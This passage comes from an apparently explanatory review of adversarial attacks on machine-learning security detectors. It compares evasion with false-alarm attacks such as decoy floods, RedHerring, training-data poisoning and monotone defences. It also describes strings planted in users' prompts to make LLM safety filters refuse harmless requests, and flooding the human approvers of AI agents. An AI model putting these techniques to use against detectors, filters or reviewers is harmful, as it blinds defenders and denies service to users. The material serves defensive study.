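| Orsini and colleagues, DeepLog (tolerant) | One-class | System logs | 5 entries per window, 30% of windows | 0.13% → 94–100% | 45% → 97.4–100% |

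The success of evasion against the extra-trees detector depended heavily on the scenario. Hossain and Moriano recommend this detector as the best compromise and describe its evasion rate as generally below 60%, but in the reverse-light-off scenario evasion succeeded 99.7% of the time.

### Why a combined score can't settle the question

Researchers who test image detectors often attack both normal and anomalous images but publish a single number. In *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) attacked detectors that look for defects in photographs of manufactured products. Their attack raises the scores of normal images and lowers those of defective ones. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 100% is perfect ranking, and 50% is no better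 than guessing. On pictures of toothbrushes, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range reduced the AUC of five detectors from between 85.3% and 100% to 0.

An AUC of 0 means that every attacked defective image scored below every attacked normal one. This can happen even if one of the two attacks fails completely. Suppose two normal images score 1 and 2, two defective ones score 3 and 4, and the threshold is 2.8. Two very different outcomes give the same AUC:

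| Normal scores under attack | Defective scores under attack | AUC | False-alarm success | Evasion success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 2.9 and 3.9 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.2 and 2.2 | 0.1 and 1.1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

*Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of two-way attack. Its main result, a 26.1% improvement in detection under attack, also combines both directions, so we can't tell from it which attack became harder.

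Attacking one class at a time is more informative. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, did this with detectors that flag images unlike their training images. They plotted detection performance separately for attacks on familiar images, attacks on unfamiliar images and attacks on both. They criticised some earlier tests of defences for leaving the familiar images unaltered, because such tests cover evasion but not false alarms. When they allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, almost all the earlier defences did worse than random guessing. They showed the score distributions for two of these defences, and attacking either class shifted them markedly.

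Even a separate AUC for each attack leaves out the threshold. In the toothbrush example, raising both normal scores by 1.5 gives 2.5 and 3.5, and the AUC falls to 75%. Lowering both defective scores by 1.5 gives 1.5 and 2.5, and the AUC is again 75%. But with a threshold of 2.8, the first change causes a false alarm on one of the two normal images, while the second lets both defective images through. Separate AUCs can therefore show whether an attacker can push scores further up or further down, but not which attack crosses a given threshold more easily.

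Measures that do use a threshold can also hide whether a detector failed through evasion or false alarms. Aloraini and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious inputs caught. It fell from 95% to 38% for the baseline and from 97% to 79% for MTH-IDS. The baseline looks weaker by this measure, but the scores don't show that it failed through evasion while MTH-IDS failed through false alarms.

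Hossain and Moriano also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four counts of right and wrong decisions and is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one no better than chance. For the single tree in the reverse-light-on scenario, it fell from 0.93 to 0.117 under the fast gradient sign method with a limit of 1. Given that scenario's mix of frames, 0.117 could equally mean that the tree missed about 93% of malicious frames and flagged almost no additional benign ones, or that it flagged about 66% of benign frames and missed almost no additional malicious ones.

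Neither of these happened when Hossain and Moriano attacked each class by itself. The tree flagged 0.6% of benign frames and missed 1.8% of malicious ones, which implies a coefficient of about 0.9. The separate and joint results can't both come from the same attack working in the same way.

### Operating point, detector type or attack strength?

If the operating point explained the results, the error rates before an attack would predict the balance between false alarms and evasion during it. We can test this with the same model as before by using the rise in missed inputs to infer how far the attack moved the scores, then moving benign scores equally far to predict the false-alarm rate.

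| Detector | Malicious inputs missed under attack | Benign inputs flagged, predicted | Benign inputs flagged, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Moriano, neural network, reverse light on | 45.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Hossain and Moriano, single tree, reverse light on | 95.0% | 85% | 1.4% |
| Aloraini and colleagues, baseline | 100% | nearly 100% | 16.2% |
| Orsini and colleagues, DeepLog (tolerant), least successful attack | 97.4% | 17% | 94% |

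For the neural network in the first row, the operating point predicts the right direction and much of the gap. It also correctly predicts that false alarms will be easier to cause in MTH-IDS, which flagged many normal frames and missed no malicious ones before the attack. For the other three detectors, the prediction is badly wrong. It assumes normally distributed scores with equal spreads, which is doubtful for near-identical denial-of-service frames, but the errors differed by type of detector. The supervised detectors resisted false alarms much better than predicted, and the one-class detector resisted them much worse.

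The type of detector may explain this pattern. The supervised detectors may behave like blocklists, which are easier to evade than to trigger. In the reverse-light-on scenario, for example, the tree may have learned that certain bytes take particular values in malicious frames and that nearly everything else is benign. DeepLog instead flags whatever it fails to predict, so almost any unfamiliar change can trigger it. Kitsune, like DeepLog, is a one-class detector. Its results fit this explanation if Clements and colleagues swapped their labels, but contradict it if the published labels are right.

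Aloraini and colleagues' experiment provides some support because both detectors faced the same altered frames. Attacks evaded the purely supervised detector, while the detector with a stage for unfamiliar attacks raised false alarms. But the detectors also used different features, and the fixed identifier protected only MTH-IDS. DeepLog also differs from the car-network detectors in its data, its limit on changes and its rule for flagging sessions. A cleaner test would compare a supervised and a one-class detector on the same data, set their thresholds to give the same error rates, and increase the permitted change in small steps.

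Weak attacks probably exaggerate the asymmetry in Hossain and Moriano's results. In the speedometer scenario, an attack meant to cause false alarms reduced them. The extra-trees detector flagged 0.2% of benign frames before the attack and 0.1% during it. The changes to the frames came from a neural network and evidently didn't transfer to the trees, so the low success rate doesn't show that it is hard to make the trees raise false alarms.

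The choice of algorithm also matters. In Hossain and Moriano's separate tests, the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods had almost no effect, and usually produced the same number of errors with a limit of 5 as with a limit of 1. Only projected gradient descent made a large difference. It differs from the basic iterative method mainly in starting from a random point within the limit, so random noise may account for much of its success. In Aloraini and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the fast gradient sign and basic iterative methods worked best. The Carlini-Wagner and elastic net attacks, which had succeeded every time on Kitsune, left the frames unchanged in those tests.

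## What must an attacker do to make false alarms harmful?

A false-alarm attacker usually has to trigger enough alarms to exhaust the people who read them, block legitimate users or get the detector switched off, whereas an evader may do real damage with a single missed input.

One evasion isn't always enough, though. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a security operations centre (SOC) monitors the network and investigates alerts. In November 2021 an intruder took over a database server there and set off about 1,100 alerts, nearly all by using it to scan and attack other machines. To stay hidden, this intruder would have had to evade detection at every step. But 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 left nothing in the network alerts that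 could have revealed them.

### A few intrusions among millions of events

Suppose a network carries 10 million benign events a day and its detector has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which produces 1,000 false alarms. If the detector also catches 18 malicious events, 1.8% of its 1,018 alarms are real. An attacker then adds 9,000 decoys, which are harmless events designed to set off the alarm. The share of real alarms falls to 0.18% (18 of 10,018), although the decoys make up less than 0.1% of the traffic.

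The detector still catches all 18 malicious events, so its false-negative rate hasn't changed. But if the analysts have time for 500 alerts a day and pick them at random, they would read about 9 of the 18 real alerts before the flood and about one during it. The chance that a particular real alert goes unread rises from 51% to 95%, which helps an intruder nearly as much as evasion would.

In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained why the share of real alarms is so low even without an attacker. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the thing it tests for is. If I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

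P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only one record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion and its false-positive rate is one in 100,000, only two thirds of its alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, while raising the false-positive rate to one in 1,000 instead reduces it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit how useful a detector can be. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still names this constraint as a main cause of alert fatigue, in which analysts overwhelmed by alerts miss real attacks.

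A very low false-positive rate doesn't protect against decoys. Axelsson grouped a day's million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 means one false alarm a day beside the two real ones. An attacker who sends 97 decoys a day reduces the share of alarms that are real to 2%, about the same as if the detector's false-positive rate were a hundred times higher.

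How many false alarms people will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of workers in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most operators stop trusting a device once half its alarms are false. He also repeated advice from a 1948 source that an intruder should tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

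Many SOCs now keep using detectors that do far worse than Axelsson's figure. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues linked only 0.01% of 115 million alerts to successful attacks. An attacker who wants a detector switched off may therefore need many more false alarms than Axelsson's figure suggests. The operator doesn't have to give up on the detector for an attacker to hide a real alert among false ones.

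### How many alerts can analysts read?

Estimates of the normal workload vary widely. Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day from one monitoring tool at a SOC with nine staff. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,060 alerts in a week from one tool at one company, including those from a simulated attack. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a median of roughly 100 a day across organisations and nearly 1,000 for the largest, but notes that no standard benchmark exists. Some of these figures probably count every alert a tool produces, and others only those that reach a person.

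Surveys have found that many alerts go uninvestigated, although companies with something to sell often pay for these surveys. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), a Ponemon Institute survey found an average of 4,330 alerts a day, with a staff of seven investigating 37% of them. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security teams, commissioned the survey. SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which also had a sponsor, reports that two thirds of teams can't keep up and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated.

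SANS also calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts. At the same pace, 9,000 decoys would take 1,500 hours, or about 188 eight-hour shifts. No team would do that work, so analysts would have to leave more alerts unread or dismiss them faster.

An attacker needs more false alarms to flood a SOC that is already busy. At an organisation with 100 alerts a day, 900 decoys would multiply the workload by ten. At the supercomputing centre, they would add less than 4% to the workload even on the quietest day.

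A patient attacker might need fewer false alarms. Defenders often respond to a recurring false alarm by adding an exception to the rule behind it, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. If an attacker keeps triggering one rule with harmless traffic, the defender may exempt that kind of traffic, and a later attack that fits the exemption could then evade detection.

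### Decoys

An attacker who sends decoys, as in the "red herring" attack that Kloft and Laskov described, can make the junk data as odd as they like instead of starting from an ordinary benign input. It therefore doesn't matter how far the threshold lies from ordinary benign data. On the centroid detector with its centre at (6, 4, 2) and a threshold of 3, a machine that opens 20 connections a minute to its usual two contacts scores 14, and the attacker can run it all day without harming anyone.

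Decoys also work against signature-based detectors, which flag traffic that matches the pattern of a known attack. These patterns are often public. For example, Uetz and colleagues used alerts from four widely used open-source systems, each of which comes with a regularly updated set of rules. An attacker can read such rules and send traffic that matches them. In the early 2000s, tools called Stick and Snot automated this against Snort, a popular signature-based detector. An attacker who composes an input from scratch can copy the pattern of a known attack, while making someone else's benign input resemble one may take a very large change.

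MITRE, an American non-profit, lists this technique in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*. (Chaff is the metal strips that an aircraft releases to confuse radar.) The attacker floods a system with data that increases the number of detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting them. The entry also covers AI agents whose actions need human approval. An attacker can trigger so many minor events or actions that reviewers have no time for anything else.

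Decoys must also compete with real alerts for the analysts' attention. Many SOCs don't read alerts in random order but rank them first. Uetz and colleagues tested a ranking based on five signs of danger:

- the severity that the rule's author assigned
- many alerts on the same machine or account within a short time
- many different kinds of alert within a short time
- kinds of alert that rarely occur
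- irregular timing, since automated benign tasks tend to repeat on a schedule

Across eight datasets, a real alert outranked a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average. So if decoys rank like ordinary false alarms, about 8% of them will rank above a typical real alert. Analysts who read the top 500 alerts will reach the real one if there are 1,000 false alarms, which put about 80 ahead of it, but may miss it if there are 10,000, which put about 800 ahead. Thousands of copies of one decoy would probably rank low, because they lack variety and rarity. An attacker who knows the ranking could do the same damage with fewer decoys by triggering several rare rules on the same machine at irregular times.

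Some systems respond to alerts automatically. Since 2020, a router at the supercomputing centre has handled some alerts this way, for example by blocking the network addresses involved. This would soon stop a flood from a few addresses, but an attacker could also exploit the blocking to cut off a legitimate user. A single alarm could be enough if the attacker forges the user's address on packets that need no reply, or shares an office connection with the user. A false-alarm attack can therefore succeed with one input when the response is automatic, as evasion can.

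### Are decoy alarms false?

Yang and colleagues divide alerts into four kinds. A true attack compromises a system or causes damage, and an attack attempt tries to do so but fails. A false positive is benign activity that the detector wrongly classifies as an attack. A benign trigger correctly matches a rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as an outdated version of Java that a company keeps for an old program. At the supercomputing centre, at least 27% of alerts were attack attempts and 49% were benign triggers, so most of the analysts' load came from alerts that were technically correct. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners elsewhere and interviewed 21, and these practitioners attributed most so-called false positives to benign triggers.

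Decoys are hard to classify as true or false alarms. If an attacker sends a known exploit to a machine that isn't vulnerable to it, the traffic looks like an attack attempt, even if the attacker never expected it to work. Harmless junk traffic is closer to a false positive, but its sender is hostile, so an analyst who traces it has found someone worth stopping.

The label makes no difference to the workload, since an analyst has to spend time on the alert either way.

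### RedHerring

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) presents an attack that makes each alarm look like a mistake to the person who checks it. The attack targets websites that use two models to moderate posts. A classifier labels each text, for example as hate speech or not. A second model, the attack detector, looks for signs that someone has altered the text to fool the classifier. If the detector flags a text, a human moderator reviews it along with both models' outputs.

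The attacker alters a text so that the detector flags it, while the classifier still labels it correctly and people still understand it the same way. A moderator who keeps seeing warnings about correctly labelled texts may stop trusting the detector. MITRE lists a similar aim, *Erode AI Model Integrity*, in which an attacker degrades a model's performance to undermine confidence in it over time.

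RedHerring needs to query both models and see their confidence scores. It works as follows:

1. Remove each word in turn and measure how much the classifier's confidence falls. Start with the word that matters most.
2. Ask BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, for words that could stand next to it.
3. Insert each suggestion in turn, and stop if one makes the detector raise a flag without changing the classifier's label.
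4. If none does, keep the suggestion that moves the detector's score furthest and go on to the next most important word.

Rusert tested three detectors on news articles and three sets of film reviews. WDR removes words one at a time and looks for a suspicious pattern in how the classifier reacts. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and raises a flag if the classifier's confidence drops. UAPAD adds a disturbance that tends to upset the classifier and raises a flag if the label changes. The table averages the results over twelve combinations of classifier and dataset:

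| Detector | Texts flagged before the attack | Texts flagged after the attack | Rise in classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 24.5% | 63.2% | 3.0 points |
| FGWS | 17.3% | 79.6% | 7.8 points |
| UAPAD | 23.4% | 62.4% | 7.7 points |

(Rusert also lists "false positive rates", but most of these are the increases, not the rates. For one set of film reviews the listed rate is 77.4%, although the detector was right about only 9.1% of texts that it should have passed, which makes the rate 90.9%.)

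The classifier became more accurate because the attack rejected any inserted word that would have made it wrong. This requirement barely weakened the attack, since the detectors' accuracy fell by about as much when Rusert dropped the requirement. The attack worked better on short texts, where one extra word is a bigger change. Detection accuracy fell by more than 50 points on the two sets of reviews that averaged about 20 words, and by 37 points on the longer texts.

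Three people then looked at 120 texts, along with both models' outputs, and judged whether each was an attack. They agreed with the detector on 87% of the unaltered texts, 67% of those altered by an ordinary evasion attack and 41% of the RedHerring texts. This supports Rusert's argument that the attack makes people distrust the detector, but the judges agreed only moderately with one another, and the test didn't measure how their trust changed over time. The detectors also flagged about a fifth of the unaltered texts, which would make them hard for a busy website to use even without an attack.

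Whether these alarms are false is also debatable. Rusert defines the detector's task as deciding whether an adversarial attack has modified a text. RedHerring is such an attack, so by that definition the detector is right to raise an alarm. The alarm is false only if its purpose is to warn that the classifier has been fooled.

### Making safety filters refuse harmless requests

Companies that offer language models often put a safety filter in front of them to block requests for dangerous help. A false alarm occurs when the filter blocks a harmless request. This can happen without an attacker, for instance when a programmer asks how to "kill" a process and the word triggers the filter. Since 2024, researchers have also searched for short, innocent-looking strings that make a filter block almost any request containing them.

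An attacker achieves little by getting their own requests refused. To do harm, they have to get the string into other people's requests, perhaps through a shared prompt template or a document that the model reads. Each refusal then immediately denies someone the service, without analysts first having to tire of false alarms. The difficulty lies mainly in reaching the victims' requests, not in the size of the change.

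### Attacks on the training data

An attacker who can influence training may be able to cause many false alarms without changing the benign inputs that will later trigger them. An early example is the dictionary attack on spam filters, described in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008). The attacker sends emails containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. The recipient marks them as spam, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam.

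Suppose a filter has learned from 1,000 spam and 1,000 normal emails, and rates a word by

share of spam containing it / (share of spam containing it + share of normal mail containing it)

The filter gives a rating of 0 to a colleague's surname that appears in five normal emails and no spam. The attacker then sends 20 dictionary emails, about 1% of the total. The surname now appears in 20 of 1,020 spam emails (1.96%) and 5 of 1,000 normal ones (0.5%), so its rating rises to 0.80. The same happens to every other uncommon word in the dictionary, and the filter begins to block ordinary mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a real spam filter, useless.

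An attacker who gradually poisons a centroid detector usually aims instead to make it accept a particular attack. Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector whose centre is an average updated with each new input. The attacker keeps sending inputs that lie just inside the threshold in the direction of the planned attack. The detector accepts them, its centre moves towards them, and eventually the attack falls within the threshold.

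If each new input replaces a fixed share 1/n of the average, every poisoned input moves the centre by 1/n of the threshold. If the detector instead remembers everything, each new input counts for less than the last. To move the centre by D times the threshold, the attacker therefore needs:

- fixed memory: n × D inputs
- unlimited memory: about n × (e^D − 1) inputs

In the earlier example, the worm scored 4.90 against a threshold of 3, so the centre has to move by 1.90, which makes D about 0.63. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 630 inputs if the detector has fixed memory and 880 if it has unlimited memory. For a much stranger attack with D = 10, the attacker needs 10,000 and 22 million. Unlimited memory gives much better protection, but it also makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate changes in the network.

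These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. Benign inputs pull the centre back, and if the attacker sends only a share ν of the traffic to a detector with fixed memory, the two forces balance when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

The worm's author would therefore need to send about 39% of the traffic. The same method can cause false alarms if the attacker drags the centre away from benign inputs. Making the detector flag the benign input (7, 5, 2) would take about 530 poisoned inputs (35% of the traffic), slightly less than evasion. But making it flag an input at the old centre would take 1,000 poisoned inputs (half the traffic). On this detector, getting one worm through is easier than turning the most typical traffic into false alarms. Dragging the centre towards the worm also causes some false alarms on the opposite side, and Kloft and Laskov showed that a limit on the false-positive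 rate puts a strict upper bound on what the poisoner can gain.

Autoencoders may be harder still to poison for evasion. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) attacked autoencoders that monitor industrial plants and regularly retrain on new data. Their attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify sensor readings. On artificial data they hid some kinds of attack, but on data from a water-treatment plant poisoning failed for all ten relevant attacks. The dictionary attack had an advantage because a spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam, so the attacker can teach it directly what to block. Kravchik and Shabtai's detector retrained only on data that had raised no alarm.

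## Does defending against one attack help with the other?

A defence against evasion doesn't necessarily protect against false alarms, and it may make them easier to cause. Moving the threshold always makes one attack harder and the other easier. A detector whose score can't be lowered by harmless features can completely rule out evasion that relies on adding them, but an attacker can then make it flag harmless files by adding suspicious features. Defences that make the score less sensitive to small changes can make both attacks harder, though researchers have seldom measured the two effects separately.

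### Moving the threshold

In the earlier linear autoencoder example, a benign input scored 0.1 and a malicious one 2.0. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 1.5 increased the score change needed for a false alarm by 1.2 and reduced the change needed for evasion by the same amount. The two required changes always add up to 1.9, the difference between the scores, so a defender who moves the threshold to make one attack harder makes the other easier.

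To make both attacks harder, the defender has to change the score itself, and even that helps only up to a limit. A straight line from a benign input to a malicious one must cross the decision boundary, and both attackers can aim for the crossing point. The smallest change that causes a false alarm and the smallest that evades detection therefore can't add up to more than the distance between the two inputs. If the inputs are 2 apart and the benign one can withstand any change smaller than 1.5, an attacker can get the malicious one past the detector with a change of about 0.5. This limit applies to every detector when the attacker can change all features freely and the change is measured in L1, L2 or L-infinity distance.

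Many detectors fall short of the limit. For example, a linear autoencoder's score doesn't depend on differences along its subspace. Suppose the two inputs above have errors in the same direction but also differ by 5 along the subspace. The distance between them is then √(1.9² + 5²), or about 5.3, but the two changes add up to only 1.9. A score that also depended on the difference along the subspace could make both attacks harder.

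### Monotone detectors

Malware authors can easily add things to a program, but removing something may break it. In a monotone detector, adding a feature can raise the score s but never lower it, so s(x′) ≥ s(x) whenever x′ is at least as large as x in every feature. An attacker who can only add features therefore can't get a flagged program past the detector.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotonic malware detector using eight of 13 categories of features, keeping those they judged hard to change in at least one direction. For example, an attacker can easily make a program import a function it never uses, but can't easily remove one that the malware needs. They dropped features that an attacker can change at will, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. Their detector caught 62% of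 malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, a drop of about 13% from an unrestricted detector. Some malware that the unrestricted detector would have caught therefore gets through without any changes.

Incer and colleagues expected attackers to have less incentive to get benign programs flagged. That is reasonable for a malware author, but not for someone who wants to block a competitor's program. An example shows how a monotone detector affects false alarms. An ordinary detector adds 3 points if an app can send text messages and 2 if it reads contacts, and subtracts 2 if it contains a map. The monotone version subtracts nothing for the map. Both raise an alarm at 4 points.

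| App | Ordinary score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|
| Malware: texts and contacts | 5 | 5 |
| Benign app: contacts and map | 0 | 2 |
| Either app after the attack: texts, contacts and map | 3 | 5 |

The malware author adds a map to the malware, and the false-alarm attacker gives the benign app the ability to send texts. The two apps then have identical features, so any detector that uses only these features must treat them alike. The ordinary detector passes both, so evasion succeeds and the false alarm fails, while the monotone detector flags both, which reverses the outcomes.

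The same reasoning applies to any detector that attackers can never evade by adding features. Such a detector must flag a malicious program combined with any benign one, so it must also flag the benign program once someone has added all the malicious program's features. Those features may do nothing, like an unused import, so the program can stay harmless. The attacker still needs a way to alter someone else's program, perhaps through a software library it uses.

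Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to reduce the loss of accuracy. Their detector for Android apps, MalSets, turns each feature's name into a list of numbers and keeps the largest number in each position across all the app's features. Adding a feature can't lower any of these maxima. MalSets then computes a weighted sum of them with no negative weights, so the score can't fall either.

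They attacked it in five ways, adding as many as 100 pieces of code from benign apps to each malicious app, and never evaded it. Without the restriction on the weights, the strongest attack evaded the same design 96.5% of the time. The restriction lowered the F1 score on unaltered apps from 48.1% to 38.4%, but a monotone detector of the kind Incer and colleagues proposed scored only 23.9%.

Herzog and colleagues note that, with a monotone detector, a benign app given all of a malicious app's features will score at least as high as the malicious one. They say this "holds for" 32% of malware when the detector uses 10,000 selected features, and for 3% when it uses every feature. Since the inequality holds for all malware, they probably mean that for this share of malware, some benign app already has all the same features that the detector uses. The detector couldn't catch such malware without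 also flagging the benign app, even if nobody had tampered with it. Using more features should therefore reduce ordinary false alarms, but it doesn't stop an attacker from adding suspicious features to a benign app.

The experiments on MalSets didn't test how few additions cause a false alarm. The number could be very small, because MalSets is designed on the assumption that one malicious feature can be enough to make an app malicious.

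Attackers also have other ways to evade monotone detectors, but Microsoft explains that they would have to remove malicious features, which Herzog and colleagues didn't test. The loss of accuracy may be avoidable, however. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one that performs equally well on suitably processed features, though finding those features is difficult.

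### Guarantees for one class

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can reverse a detector's decision. Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing can protect inputs on both sides of the threshold, but other certificates protect only one class.

Convex scores give a simple example. The graph of a convex function never falls below any of its tangents, so

s(x + δ) ≥ s(x) + ∇s(x) · δ

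where ∇s(x) is the gradient at x. To bring a flagged input down to the threshold T, an attacker therefore needs an L2 change of at least

(s(x) − T) / ‖∇s(x)‖

Suppose the score is x² for a single feature x, and the threshold is 4. A malicious input at x = 5 scores 25 with gradient 10, so the certificate guarantees that evasion needs a change of at least 21/10 = 2.1 (the actual minimum is 3). A benign input at x = 1 scores 1 with gradient 2. Moving it to x = 2, a change of 1, is enough to cause a false alarm, although the same calculation gives 3/2 = 1.5. The calculation fails here because the tangent only limits how fast the score can fall, and a false alarm requires the score to rise. A defender who cares more about false alarms could use a concave score, which curves the other way and gives the guarantee to benign inputs instead.

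The defence in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) also protects only the malicious class. A PDF file stores its contents as a tree of objects, and the guarantees cover attackers who insert or delete objects in a limited number of branches. One guarantee is that no deletions within any two main branches can make a malicious PDF pass as benign. Extending the guarantees to more branches makes evasion harder but may raise the false-positive rate, even when no attacker is trying to cause false alarms, because heavily altered malicious files can resemble benign ones.

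Limiting how much certain features can affect the score may help against both attacks. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) separates features that are easy for an attacker to change from those that are hard to change. For example, malware that secretly mines cryptocurrency can rename a telltale function to hide it. One verified property limits how far changes to the easy features can lower the score. If the malware scores well above the threshold, an attacker can't evade detection by changing only these features.

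A limit on how far easy changes can lower the score also limits how far they can raise it, provided that the limit applies to every input and the attacker can also reverse each change. Reversing a larger increase would lower the score by more than the limit allows. If the limit is 2, easy changes can't hide a malicious input that scores 3 above the threshold, or make a benign input that scores 3 below it set off an alarm. The defence makes both attacks harder, as long as the detector can still separate the classes while relying so little on features that are easy to change.

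### Training on altered inputs

In adversarial training, the designer attacks the detector while training it and teaches it to handle the altered inputs. A one-class detector has only benign inputs to train on, so the simplest version of this defence addresses false alarms. Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, trained an autoencoder in two repeated steps:

1. For each normal image X, use projected gradient descent to find the change δ, of at most ε per pixel, that moves the network's internal description of the image as far as possible.
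2. Adjust the network to reduce ‖X − Dec(Enc(X + δ))‖² + γ‖Enc(X + δ) − Enc(X)‖².

Enc is the part of the network that compresses an image, and Dec is the part that rebuilds it. The first term trains the network to rebuild the original image from the altered one, and the second trains it to give both images the same compressed form. Salehi and colleagues set γ to 0.1. They set ε to 0.2 for handwritten digits and 0.05 for more detailed images.

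If the first term fell to zero, the reconstruction of an altered training image would be the original image. The altered image differs from the original by at most ε in each pixel, so the root-mean-squared reconstruction error couldn't exceed ε. With ε at 0.05, no permitted change to these training images could cause a false alarm at a threshold above 0.05. In practice, training won't reduce the term to zero, and the limit on the error may not hold for new images.

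The effect on evasion is indirect. An ordinary autoencoder may copy an anomaly well because it has learned general features that normal and anomalous images share. Salehi and colleagues show that an ordinary autoencoder trained on the digit 8 copies a 1 accurately, whereas their autoencoder turns the 1 into an 8. The anomaly therefore starts with a higher score in their method, which may make evasion harder, but their autoencoder never trains on anomalies that an attacker has altered to score lower.

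In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, Lo, Oza and Patel (2021) point out that Salehi and colleagues attacked only normal images. They also criticise APAE, another autoencoder defence, because its designers attacked only anomalies. Neither evaluation can show whether protecting against one attack made the detector more vulnerable to the other.

Lo and colleagues raised the scores of normal images and lowered those of anomalies, with the same algorithm and the same limit on the change. Their defence rebuilds the autoencoder's internal description from a few main patterns in normal data, which removes much of the attacker's change. The autoencoder should then still copy normal images well but make anomalies look normal, so that an anomaly's output differs from its input and its score stays high. They report large improvements across eight attacks, five datasets and seven detectors.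 The design addresses both attacks, but the training alters only normal images.

Mirzaei and colleagues addressed this gap in 2025 by making artificial anomalies. They distorted each normal image in at least two ways, such as rotating it or erasing part of it, and repeated this until a statistical test indicated that the result was no longer normal. During training, they attacked both the normal and the distorted images while teaching the network to move the two groups apart. This can make both attacks harder, unlike changing the threshold. They tested the detector with strong attacks, including projected gradient descent with 1,000 steps, but their main result doesn't separate false-alarm attacks from evasion. The protection against evasion may also be weaker for real anomalies that don't resemble the artificial ones.

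With labelled malware, a designer can train a detector against evasion. Herzog and colleagues retrained their detectors every month on 400 newly labelled apps. Including malware that an attacker had altered, instead of using only unaltered apps, reduced the attack's success rate against DRMD, a neural-network detector, from 100% to 26%. The rate against Drebin, a linear detector, stayed at 100%. They didn't try to cause false alarms, so it isn't known whether this training made them easier to cause in DRMD.

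### A bound on the false-positive rate

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on how much an attacker can raise the false-positive rate by altering benign data. Let P be the distribution of benign inputs before the attack and Q their distribution afterwards. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. The theorem states that

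|false-positive rate under Q − false-positive rate under P| ≤ total variation distance between P and Q

The proof is short. The inputs that the detector flags are one such set, so the difference for that set can't exceed the largest difference for any set. The theorem assumes that the detector stays the same during the attack, but otherwise it applies to any detector. (Zhang and colleagues count disruptive responses, such as disconnecting a computer, as false positives, but the argument works equally well for alarms.)

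A small perturbation doesn't guarantee a small total variation distance. If a feature is always a whole number in benign data and the attacker adds 0.01 to it, no altered input could have occurred before the attack. The distance is then 1, its maximum, so the detector could flag every input without violating the bound.

The bound is also loose for smoother data. Suppose benign inputs follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and the attacker shifts them all one standard deviation in one direction. The total variation distance is 2Φ(0.5) − 1, or about 0.38, so under the bound a false-positive rate of 0.1% could rise to about 38%. The true worst case for this shift is 1 − Φ(3.09 − 1), or about 1.8%.

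The theorem is more useful if the attacker can alter only a small share of benign inputs, because the distance can't exceed that share. An attacker who can alter 0.1% of benign inputs can raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, no matter how large the changes are. But on a network with 10 million benign events a day, that still allows up to 10,000 extra false alarms a day.

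Zhang and colleagues also analyse a gate, a second check that must approve a response before the system carries it out. They prove that a gate can't increase disruptive false positives. By the same logic, it can't reduce missed attacks, and an evader needs to fool only one of the two checks. A gate therefore gives more protection against false alarms but less against evasion.

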